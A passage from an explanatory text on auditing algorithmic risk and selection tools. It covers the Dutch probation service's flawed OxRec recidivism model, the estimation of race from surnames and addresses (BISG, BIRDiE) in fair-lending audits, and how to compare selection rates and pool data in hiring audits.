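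The first two faults cancelled out for people who had served less than six months. The software classed them as non-prisoners and then, because of the swap, gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. Correcting only the swap would therefore give these people the wrong formula. The probation service corrected the swap in autumn 2025, according to the justice ministry's reply to the inspectors (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). The ministry also mentioned other adjustments, but did not say whether they included the six-month rule.

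### How wrong the estimates were

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors generated all roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs. They calculated the risk for each twice, once with the model as its developers intended and once as the probation service had implemented it. The second calculation also left out two variables that the service did not use.

| Share of possible input combinations | Any new offence | Violent offence |
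|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Percentage too low, whether or not the category changed | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate, in percentage points | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Average overestimate, in percentage points | 6.2 | 0.8 |

No estimate was exactly right, but most errors were too small to change the category. The largest errors were more than 15 points for any new offence and about 5 points for violence, where the two formulas differ less.

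The simulation counted every combination once, regardless of how many people it describes. It measured how far the software departed from the intended model, not how often the tool was wrong about who would reoffend. News reports simplified these results. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which sounds like one in five real people. The inspectors' own summary makes that reading more likely by describing the 21% as a share of "cases".

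The difference could reverse the main finding, that OxRec usually understated risk. In the Dutch sample that Fazel and colleagues used, 6,938 of the 9,072 prisoners had served less than six months, so the swap would not have affected them. It would have understated the risk of the 1,962 who had served longer and overstated the risk of all 6,329 non-prisoners. Among similar people, the swap alone produces about three overestimates for every underestimate. But the other faults mostly lower the estimates, and the service's recent caseload may differ from the Dutch sample, so the overall direction of the error remains uncertain. The service could find out by running both versions of the model on the answers its staff have entered since 2018.

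### A Swedish model in the Netherlands

Even with correct code, the Dutch service would have been using OxRec on a different population from the one it was fitted to. The developers had fitted it to 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service also used it on people who had never been in prison, including suspects who had not been convicted. In Sweden, 59% of released prisoners committed a new offence within two years, compared with 44% of released prisoners in the Netherlands and 28% of Dutch non-prisoners.

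The original model predicted far too much reoffending, so Fazel and colleagues recalibrated it before the service adopted it. For a person whose weights sum to zero, the Swedish formula gives a risk of 71%, while the two Dutch versions give 54% and 43%. Recalibration lowered the overall level of predicted risk and shrank all the weights by a common factor, but it kept their relative sizes from the Swedish formula.

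The tool also became worse at ranking people. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not. A coin toss would give 0.5. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in the original Swedish study and 0.68 in the Dutch one. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues measured 0.71 in England (*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, 2023). Of the people they followed, 43% reoffended violently within two years, compared with 16% of the Dutch prisoners. A tool can therefore rank people about equally well in two countries but need to give very different predicted risks. A deployer who checks only the AUC will miss this, because the AUC stays the same when everyone's predicted risk rises or falls without changing their order.

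The inspectors also found that 11 of the 13 inputs had different definitions in the Netherlands. The Swedish study counted people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch service also counts volunteering and caring for one's own children.

The tool omits two of the original variables. The Dutch test data did not record severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the tool scores everyone as not having it, and staff cannot enter it even when they know about it. The tool therefore underestimates the risk of people who have it. The service dropped migration background to avoid direct discrimination. Instead, the tool gives everyone 30.75% of that variable's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background.

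The Swedish model gives migration background a negative weight (−0.1275 for any new offence), so having one lowered a person's predicted risk. Replacing each person's value with the average therefore raises the estimate for people with a migration background and lowers it for everyone else. In the prisoners' formula, when the other weights sum to zero, the increase is about three percentage points and the decrease about one. The Swedish pattern may not hold in the Netherlands, but removing a protected trait from a model does not always help the group that the law protects.

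The developers and the inspectors disagree about whether recalibration was enough. Fazel and colleagues chose not to estimate new weights because, after recalibration, the predicted number of reoffenders matched the observed number. They added that a new model may be necessary if the inputs have very different effects in the new population. The inspectors reply that the weights depend on one another, so a developer who removes a variable should refit them all. The inspectors' argument is stronger for individual predictions, because the total can be correct even if the estimates for people with psychosis are consistently too low. But nobody has fitted a Dutch model, so it is unclear how much accuracy the service would gain.

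Drift could have made the estimates even worse. The Dutch test used people assessed in 2011 and 2012, and the service did not repeat it after adopting the tool. A new validation is now under way, according to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. A calibration test would probably have exposed the swap too, if it had examined prisoners and non-prisoners separately. In a combined test, estimates that were too high for one group could have offset those that were too low for the other.

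Correct code does not show that a tool suits the people it is used to assess. The inspectors found no mistakes in the calculations of three other tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, but they found no evidence that anyone had tested two of these, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, on a Dutch population.

### Seven years without detection

Probation officers reviewed every OxRec result, but the faults went unnoticed from 2018 until the inspection. Several things made them hard to notice. A single outcome cannot prove that an estimate of 54% should have been 43%, and officers often never learn whether a person reoffended. The software did not show them the weights. Officers also heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as a coin toss, and they entered their final assessment immediately after seeing the tool's.

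In 2023 and 2024, officers' final assessments matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. The officers might have reached the same view without the tool, so this figure does not measure how much it influenced them. Some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said the tool could be decisive in doubtful cases, and others said they could certainly depart from it. The inspectors did not examine whether the faults changed the advice courts received.

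They warned the service in July 2025, but it did not stop using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. The Ministry of Justice and Security said it took time to prepare a responsible pause. At the usual rate, staff would have used the tool about 25,000 times in those seven months, though the service corrected the swap partway through. The service has promised to verify the software fully before using OxRec again.

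If the service still has the answers, it can recalculate each score and identify the people whose risk category was wrong. The ministry is right that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed the officers' advice, because nobody can reconstruct their judgement. It says the same about the sentences.

### Neighbourhood and income

The inspectors' findings about discrimination rest on different evidence from their findings about error. OxRec uses a neighbourhood score and the person's income level. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classifies both as likely proxies for race or nationality, so using them can amount to indirect discrimination. Under the institute's framework, an organisation may use such variables only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the predictions, no reasonable alternative exists, and the benefits outweigh the harm. The service had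 not shown any of this, and the inspectors concluded that its current use of the variables was unlawful.

The inspectors concluded that the service used risky variables without the required justification. They did not compare scores or errors between people with and without a migration background, so their report cannot establish whether OxRec put one group at a disadvantage, or by how much. The service had earlier defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changes the estimated risk by only 0–2% on average. The inspectors argued that a variable with so little effect is unlikely to improve the predictions much. The same figure also suggests that removing the score would do little to reduce any disparity.

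The government accepts that the two variables could discriminate indirectly, but not that they necessarily do. In answers to a member of parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen said that distinctions based on neighbourhood and income can be justified under strict conditions. The service will remove a variable only if its review finds the distinction unjustified. Van Bruggen also said there were no known cases in which the algorithm had demonstrably led to an undeservedly heavier sentence. This is weak reassurance, because the ministry also says that nobody can trace the tool's effect on past decisions.

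### What the 2020 critique could not reveal

Gijs van Dijck, a law professor at Maastricht University, had raised the neighbourhood problem in 2020. He based his critique on the research behind the tool and concluded that it had wide margins of error. Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* reports that he could neither show nor rule out ethnic profiling, and that he thought it better to stop using OxRec in Dutch legal practice for the time being. The probation service judged that there was no discrimination and did not investigate.

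His main concerns held up, and much of the inspectors' case against the Swedish model also came from published research. But published studies could not reveal the swap, the six-month rule or the wrong drug weight, because all three were in the probation service's own software. The developers' online calculator could not reveal them either, because it was a separate program. Published documents are also easy to misread. In *Predicting Recidivism Risk Meets AI Act*, van Dijck (2022) wrote that the Dutch study followed the Swedish definitions as closely as possible, citing the supplementary table in which the inspectors later counted 11 differences.

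Someone could have detected the swap without an inspector. The formulas and weights were public, and each advisory report gave the tool's percentage. With the 13 answers for one person on probation, someone could have recalculated the risk and seen that it did not match the reported percentage.

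## Estimating race and sex when they are not recorded

Auditors need to compare groups, but often nobody has recorded who belongs to which. In US lending, the main reason is Regulation B, which generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race or sex so that they cannot hold the answer against them. Home loans are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect and report this information. Lenders still test their other products, such as credit cards and car loans, for gaps between groups without knowing who is in each group. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, and found that people at regulated lenders almost universally believed they were expected to test their models for discrimination.

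Employers may ask applicants about race and sex, but many decline to answer. In the pymetrics data, 60% declined to give their race. Some may suspect that the employer will use the answer against them. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes the same fear among patients, which leaves US health plans without race data on most of their members.

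### From a name and an address to a probability

The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed and the CFPB later adopted. It combines two census tables, one of surnames by race and one of places by race. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, let *u<sub>r</sub>* be the share of people with that surname who belong to group *r*, and *v<sub>r</sub>* the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The probability that the person belongs to group *r* is then

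$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{u_r v_r}{\sum_k u_k v_k}$$

where the sum runs over all the groups.

Take an invented surname whose bearers are 55% White, 40% Black and 5% other. The applicant lives in a census tract (a small area for which the census publishes counts by race) that is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's White residents, 8 in 100,000 of its Black residents and 2 in 100,000 of everyone else. The factor of 100,000 cancels, so

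$$P(\text{Black} \mid s,g) = \frac{0.40 \times 8}{0.55 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 8 + 0.05 \times 2} = \frac{3.20}{3.85} \approx 83\%$$

The address raises the probability from 40% to 83%. If the same person lived in a tract that was home to 2 of every 100,000 White residents, 0.5 of every 100,000 Black residents and 1 of every 100,000 other residents, the probability would be 15%.

Multiplying the two terms is valid only if surname and address are independent within each racial group. Relatives who share a surname often live near each other, which breaks this assumption. Using broad racial categories also breaks it. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) points out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. A variant called BIFSG adds a third term, the share of the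 group that has the person's first name, and also requires first names to be independent of surname and address within each group.

The census tables must also be representative of the people who apply. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) examines mortgage applicants in Los Angeles, where 45% of residents but 17% of the applicants studied were Hispanic. An auditor who estimates applicants' race from the makeup of all residents will overestimate how many applicants are Hispanic.

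Auditors usually estimate sex from the first name alone, using the share of people with that name whom official records list as female. This works well for most common names but badly for names that both sexes use. Errors in sex labels distort the measured gap in the same way as the errors in race labels described below.

BISG is least reliable for Black Americans, the group that US fair-lending cases most often concern. Because of slavery, Black and White Americans share many surnames, so a surname is weaker evidence of race for them than for Hispanic or Asian Americans. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) compared BISG's estimates with the race that small-business owners reported on applications for pandemic loans. For every Black owner that BISG identified correctly, it made more than two errors, either missing a Black owner or labelling someone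 else as Black.

### Three ways to use the probabilities

An auditor who uses a threshold counts a person as Black only if the probability exceeds a chosen value, and drops people who reach it for no group. The applicant with an 83% probability counts as Black at a threshold of 80% and disappears from the audit at 90%. Assigning each person to the most likely group keeps everyone, but treats a probability of 51% like one of 99%. Weighting avoids both problems by splitting each person between groups. The same applicant counts as 0.83 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a White one. If *Y* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and *p* is the BISG probability, the estimated approval rate for group *r* is

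$$\hat{\mu}_r = \frac{\sum_i Y_i\, p_{ir}}{\sum_i p_{ir}}$$

Weighting can hide a gap completely, even though it looks like the most careful method. Suppose 50 Black and 50 White applicants all share a surname and a tract. The lender approves 25 of the Black applicants and 35 of the White ones, so the true rates are 50% and 70%. BISG gives all 100 people the same probabilities, 50% Black and 50% White. Each of the 60 approvals therefore counts half for each group, and the auditor calculates 30/50 = 60% for both.

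Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, showed that the error comes from the covariance between race and outcome that remains among people with the same name and address. With enough data, the estimated rate for group *r* is wrong by

$$-\frac{E\left[\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\, R_r \mid s, g)\right]}{P(R_r = 1)}$$

where *R<sub>r</sub>* is 1 for members of the group. In the example the covariance for Black applicants is 0.25 − 0.60 × 0.50 = −0.05, and dividing by 0.50 gives an overestimate of 10 points. If the lender approves Black applicants less often than White applicants with the same name and address everywhere, weighting always understates the gap.

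Weighting gives the right answer if approval is unrelated to race among applicants with the same inputs to the BISG estimate. McCartan and colleagues note that this could hold for an algorithm if the estimate included every input the algorithm uses. That is rarely possible in credit, because no census table breaks race down by payment history. The error from thresholds is harder to reason about, because it can go in either direction and depends on the auditor's cut-off.

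### How labelling errors change a gap

Suppose a lender approves 70% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 50/70 = 0.71, below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. The auditor has only BISG labels. Of the people labelled Black, 75% are Black and 25% are White, and of those labelled White, 90% are White and 10% are Black. The auditor therefore calculates

- labelled Black: 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% = 55%
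- labelled White: 0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 50% = 68%

The ratio is now 55/68 = 0.81, and the lender passes. In general, if *a* and *b* are the shares of correct labels in the two labelled groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by *a* + *b* − 1. Here the measured gap is 20 × 0.65 = 13 points. An auditor who knows *a* and *b* can divide it by 0.65 to recover the true gap of 20 points.

Both the calculation and the correction assume that the lender approves mislabelled people at the same rate as the rest of their true group. This is doubtful with BISG, because it labels people partly by address, which is also related to income. White people labelled Black tend to live in areas with many Black residents, which are often poorer, and Black people labelled White tend to live in richer areas.

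Suppose 1,000 applicants are labelled Black and 3,000 are labelled White, with the same shares of errors as before. The lender approves 30% of the 250 White applicants labelled Black and 70% of the 300 Black applicants labelled White. The true approval rates can still be 70% for White applicants and 50% for Black applicants if the lender approves 73.7% of the correctly labelled White applicants and 42% of the correctly labelled Black applicants.

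| | White | Black | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True approval rates | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| BISG labels, errors unrelated to approval | 68% | 55% | 0.81 |
| BISG labels, errors related to neighbourhood | 73% | 39% | 0.53 |

The labels are equally accurate in the last two rows, so an auditor who knows only the overall accuracy of a vendor's race estimates cannot tell whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

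### Errors in both directions

Such estimates can be checked in North Carolina, where the public voter file contains names, addresses and self-reported race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used BIFSG to assign 1.85 million voters to their most likely group. Of those labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black, and 86% of those labelled White had reported being White. These shares are close to those in the constructed example. But 32% of all Black voters were labelled White.

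The team then gave each voter the average car-insurance premium for that voter's ZIP code, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' by self-reported race, and $3.42 higher by estimated label. The labels would have shrunk the difference to $1.71 if mislabelled people had paid the average for their true group. After adjusting for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the difference was still larger by label ($2.27) than by self-report ($1.74). For Asian voters, the unadjusted difference was $2.04 by self-report and $1.77 by label, so the same labels overstated the difference for Black voters and understated it for Asian voters.

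This experiment probably exaggerates the role of neighbourhood. The premiums are quotes for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so they vary only with ZIP code, age and sex. Real premiums also depend on driving records and cars, so location would account for less of their variation. But the mechanism is plausible wherever prices or approvals vary with location.

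Greenwald and colleagues studied about 12,000 small-business loan applicants on the online marketplace Lendio from 2017 to 2019 and found that BISG made the gap in approval rates between Black and non-Black applicants look smaller. When they estimated race from LinkedIn photographs, using a trained classifier and then human review, the approval rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for non-Black applicants. The original working paper gives the gap under BISG as 1.3 points, which fits its statement that BISG understated the gap by 43%. Fisher and colleagues cite the BISG figure as 1.4 points.

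The photographs are not a perfect benchmark either, but in the pandemic-loan data they matched self-reported race much better than BISG did (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.52). Greenwald and colleagues also suggest that lenders may have adapted to regulators' use of BISG. A lender can shrink the measured gap by approving more people with a high BISG probability of being Black, whether or not they are Black. The difference between the two measures was larger at banks and other conventional lenders than at lightly regulated online lenders, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because the two kinds of lender differ in many other ways.

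### The Ally dispute

The biggest public dispute over these methods concerned Ally, one of the largest US car lenders. Ally set an interest rate for each borrower based on risk, let the dealer add a markup, and shared the extra revenue with the dealer. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department announced that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than similar white borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty. The Justice Department estimated that the average victim paid an extra $200 to $300 over the life of the loan.

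Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice inferred it from surnames and addresses in a portfolio of about 2.1 million loans, with a method whose accuracy "has been widely questioned", according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *CFPB and DOJ Enter Into First Joint Fair Lending Consent Order* (2013). The National Automobile Dealers Association complained that the Bureau was keeping its methodology secret, according to American Banker's *CFPB DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry*. Better race data would not have answered the dealers' other objection, quoted by the Associated Press, that the public could not tell whether the Bureau had allowed for legitimate reasons for different rates, such as a dealer cutting the rate to fit a customer's monthly budget.

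The Bureau published an assessment of BISG in 2014. This only partly addressed the complaint about secrecy because, as Fisher and colleagues note, the Bureau did not explain in it how it turned the probabilities into an estimate of the disparity. That step largely determines whether the estimate is too high or too low. A study commissioned by a lenders' trade association found that BISG overstated gaps in mortgage data, and Republican staff in the House of Representatives called the Bureau's work "junk science" in the title of a 2015 report. In 2018 Congress cancelled the Bureau's guidance on car lending but left ECOA unchanged.

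Ally settled without admitting the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ally to Pay $98 Million to Settle Claims By CFPB, DOJ* (2013), so no court tested the method. The true gap was larger than the agencies said if labelling errors were unrelated to markups, but it could have been smaller if dealers charged everyone more in areas where many minority borrowers live. The critics were right that the proxy was not accurate enough to take on trust, but its errors did not show that there was no gap. The Bureau would also need evidence of intentional discrimination to bring such a case under the 2026 Regulation B rule.

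### Reporting a range

One response is to stop estimating a single gap and calculate every gap that the data allow. Consider again the 100 applicants with the same name and tract, of whom 50 are Black and 60 have approvals. At least 10 of the approved applicants must be Black, because there are only 50 White applicants to fill the 60 places. At most 50 can be. The Black approval rate is therefore somewhere between 20% and 100%. If *p* is the share who are Black and *q* the share approved, the share who are both lies between

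$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(p,\; q)$$

In a tract where 95 of the 100 applicants are Black, the same formula puts the Black approval rate between 58% and 63%. The auditor repeats the calculation for every combination of name and place, then adds up the minimums and the maximums separately. The range is narrow when the proxy nearly determines race, or when nearly everyone who shares a name and place gets the same decision. Collecting more applications from the same population reduces sampling error but does not narrow the range itself.

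Kallus and colleagues tried this on 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they also had self-reported race. They used county, income or both as the proxy, because the public data contain no surnames. Every range they calculated for the gap between one group and the rest contained the true gap, but all the ranges were wide and included zero. Surnames would presumably have narrowed them. In a separate test on dosing of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to establish that the dosing algorithm served Asian patients worse.

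A range of possible disparities that includes zero does little to help a regulator decide whether to open a case. It is still more informative than a precise figure that depends on an unstated assumption, and a lender could use the range to challenge such a figure.

### Using surnames to separate race from place

McCartan and colleagues' method, BIRDiE, drops the assumption behind weighting and instead assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share the other recorded characteristics. Surname then acts as an instrument, a variable linked to the outcome only through race once area and the other characteristics are fixed.

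A small example shows why this helps. In one tract, 80% of applicants with surname 1 are Black and the rest are White, and the lender approves 54% of them. Only 10% of those with surname 2 are Black, and the lender approves 68%. If *k* is the Black approval rate and *w* the White one, then

$$0.8k + 0.2w = 54\% \qquad 0.1k + 0.9w = 68\%$$

The only solution is *k* = 50% and *w* = 70%. Real data are noisy and contain thousands of surnames, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model to all of them instead of solving the equations exactly.

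McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. Weighting voters by their race probabilities produced an estimate of 24.1 points, assigning each voter to the most likely group produced 32.5, and BIRDiE produced 48.5. BIRDiE was much more accurate than the other two methods but still underestimated the gap by about six points, and the test used party registration rather than credit decisions.

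The assumption fails if a loan officer discriminates by name, which an auditor may be trying to detect. It also fails if surnames reveal differences within a broad group, such as the difference in income between Asian Americans of Indian and Vietnamese origin. Auditors can classify surnames roughly by origin and check whether the estimate changes, but they cannot fully test the assumption without knowing people's race.

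Fisher and colleagues apply a similar idea with ordinary regression, using the BISG probabilities in place of race. They tested it on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles in 2023, where the Black approval rate was 86.9% of the White rate. With weighting, estimates of this ratio were too high, and the typical error was 10.6 percentage points, enough to turn 87% into about 97%, close to equality. Using regression and adjusting the census figures for applicants' incomes reduced the error to 2.2 points.

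The public data have no surnames, so the team generated them at random according to each applicant's race. This favoured the method, because it made surnames unrelated to approval within each race. In a simulation where location directly affected approval by about 30 points, regression became less accurate than the simpler methods. Using surnames without addresses avoids this problem, but the estimates are noisier and need more applicants.

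### Asking people and linking records

With self-reports, an auditor does not have to estimate race or sex for the people who answer, but those people may differ from the ones who do not. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 Black applicants. Forty of the 100 state their race, and the lender approves 26 of them (65%) but only 24 of the other 60 (40%). If the approval rate for White applicants is 70%, both overall and among those who state their race, an auditor who uses only the self-reports gets a Black-to-White approval ratio of 65/70 = 0.93, while the ratio for all applicants is 50/70 = 0.71.

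The auditor can look for this problem by comparing the approval rates of applicants who answered and those who did not, since the lender has decisions for both. A difference suggests the problem may be present. Similar rates make it less likely but do not rule it out, because non-response may raise one group's measured rate and lower another's. The problem is more likely if the lender asks only after the decision, because rejected applicants then have less reason to reply.

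Self-reports also record how people see themselves, which is not always how others see them. Perceived race may be the better measure for testing whether loan officers treat people differently by race, as Greenwald and colleagues argue. Legal restrictions on asking also limit lenders' use of self-reports. Regulators can lift these restrictions by making collection compulsory, as Congress did for mortgages. The CFPB issued a rule in March 2023 to do the same for small-business loans, despite opposition from banks and members of Congress.

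Linkage obtains applicants' race from existing records, without asking them again. The lender sends names, addresses and decisions to a public body or another trusted organisation that holds records of race. That organisation matches the two sets and returns only totals for each group, so the lender never learns any individual's race. Xin and colleagues regard such intermediaries as more reliable, in many cases, than inferring race from names. But the intermediaries need legal permission to use the records, and the two sets often lack a shared identifier such as a social security number. Even in North Carolina's voter data, 22.1% of records either lacked race or did not match the commercial file that McCartan and colleagues used to locate addresses. People who have recently moved or changed their name are harder to match, so an auditor should compare decisions for matched and unmatched applicants,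 as well as for those who did and did not report their race.

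## Comparing selection rates

Once auditors know or have estimated who belongs to which group, they can compare how often each group gets the favourable result. They don't need to know what happened to people afterwards. This makes the comparison useful in hiring, where employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. The comparison supports only the weakest of the five claims, that outcomes differ, and even that finding can change depending on which applicants and jobs the auditor includes.

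### The ratio and the significance test

The US standard for hiring comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted jointly. The auditor finds the group *h* with the highest selection rate. The impact ratio for any other group *g* is

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_h}$$

where *s* is the selection rate. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

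Because a ratio can fall below 0.8 by luck, auditors often add a pooled two-proportion z-test. It compares the gap with the gaps that chance would produce if both groups had the same true selection rate. If *n<sub>g</sub>* and *n<sub>h</sub>* people apply from the two groups, and the employer selects a share *p* of all of them together, then

$$z = \frac{s_h - s_g}{\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n_h}}}$$

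If two groups have the same underlying selection rate, *z* will still fall above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time by chance, so auditors usually call a gap significant when *z* is outside that range.

Suppose an employer selects 240 of 400 White applicants (60%) and 22 of 50 Black applicants (44%). The ratio is 0.73 and *z* is about 2.2, so the gap is statistically significant. Another employer also selects 240 of 400 White applicants, but 13 of 30 Black applicants (43%). Its ratio is slightly worse, at 0.72, but *z* is only about 1.8, so the auditor cannot rule out chance.

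If the true rate for Black applicants is 44%, the test will detect the gap about 40% of the time with 30 Black applicants, just under 60% of the time with 50, and 80% of the time with about 95. Adding more White applicants would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. A non-significant result for a small group is therefore weak evidence that the employer treats the groups alike.

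*Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) found in simulations that the ratio, when used without a significance test, often signalled adverse impact when there was no real difference between the groups. For example, if an employer's true selection rate is 20% for both Black and White applicants and 50 people from each group apply, the observed Black rate will fall below four-fifths of the White rate more than a quarter of the time.

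The agencies knew about both problems. *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, describes an employer that hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer White applicant, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The agencies would not treat this as adverse impact unless the pattern continued. They still preferred the ratio to a significance test in most cases, because a test often fails to detect even a large real difference in a small sample. The Labor Department's contract-compliance office, OFCCP, uses the z-test with a cut-off of 2.0 for pools of 30 or more. For smaller pools it uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability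 directly from the possible ways of dividing the selections between the groups.

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve in both groups, but the Black average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. If 90% of White applicants pass the cut-off, the ratio is 0.93. It falls to 0.76 if half pass and to 0.57 if only 10% do. A vendor can therefore report a good ratio at a lenient cut-off for a model that employers later use with a stricter one.

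When nearly everyone passes, the ratio of selection rates can be close to 1 even if one group is rejected far more often. The EEOC gives the example of a ban on applicants with arrest records that would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people nationwide. The ratio is 90/96, or 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies would count this as adverse impact, since the guidelines include smaller gaps that are both statistically and practically significant.

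The guidelines may soon be rescinded. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretation, effective January 2027. The proposal then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would not change Title VII, so rejected applicants could still use the same statistics in court.

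### Who counts as an applicant

Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people start an online assessment. Ninety of the White people and 60 of the Black people finish it, and the employer selects 54 White people and 30 Black people from those who finished. The selection rates are 60% and 50% among people who finished, a ratio of 0.83, but 54% and 30% among people who started, a ratio of 0.56.

Under the EEOC's guidance, a person becomes an applicant by showing interest in the job and stops being one by voluntarily withdrawing, which supports using the 0.83 figure. But the employer may still have to justify requirements that discourage one group more than others. An auditor should report both figures, because abandoning a long assessment is not fully voluntary.

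Dropping out is a concern with pymetrics, whose assessment has at least 12 games. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the pattern of missing games differed significantly between Black players and both White and Asian players. By default, pymetrics excluded from its analyses players who had missed more than two games.

Recruitment also changes the applicant pool. An employer that advertises widely in Black neighbourhoods may attract more applicants who do not meet the requirements, and its selection-rate ratio will then fall even if it hires more Black workers than before. The guidelines make an exception when special recruiting programmes produce an unusual pool of minority or female applicants.

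### Combining jobs

An employer is hiring for two jobs, and 500 White and 100 Black people apply for each.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 300 (60%) | 40 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 200 (40%) | 56 (56%) | 1.40 |
| Both jobs pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 96 of 200 (48%) | 0.96 |

Job A disadvantages Black applicants, and job B disadvantages White applicants, whose impact ratio for that job is 0.71. Both gaps are statistically significant, but they largely offset each other when the jobs are pooled, which gives a ratio of 0.96.

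Pooling can also create a gap. Suppose one job has a selection rate of 80% for every race and another has a rate of 20%. If 400 of 500 White applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%, a ratio of 0.47. To avoid this error, the auditor can calculate how many Black applicants would be selected for each job at its overall rate, then add up the differences between the actual and expected numbers. The Mantel–Haenszel test is based on this idea. Differences in opposite directions can still cancel out. For jobs A and B, the totals are 96 actual selections and 99 expected, which look almost equal.

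The guidelines start by comparing selection rates within each job. This makes sense because a Black applicant rejected for a finance job gains nothing if the employer favours Black applicants for warehouse work. But many jobs have too few applicants to test, so the guidelines allow the auditor to use evidence from a longer period, or from places that use the same procedure in similar circumstances. Combining an employer's jobs is reasonable when they use the same model and cut-off and show similar gaps. Pooling across a vendor's clients can describe the vendor's total effect, but no employer makes its decisions at that level. The choice matters in practice because New York City's guidance for hiring audits appears to allow vendors to pool data from several employers.

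A screening algorithm is usually only one of several stages in hiring. If the whole process for a job shows no adverse impact, federal agencies normally do not examine its components, an approach known as the "bottom line". An employer whose interviews offset a gap in its screening could therefore avoid their scrutiny but still lose in court. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result is no defence against claims by applicants whom one component eliminated.

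### What the pymetrics records revealed

Bommasani and colleagues examined pooling using records of 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, starting in December 2018. pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. All the pooled ratios are therefore at least 0.90, which agrees with the company's own analysis.

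The team then examined each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratio to the White rate | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correcting for multiple tests | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
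| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
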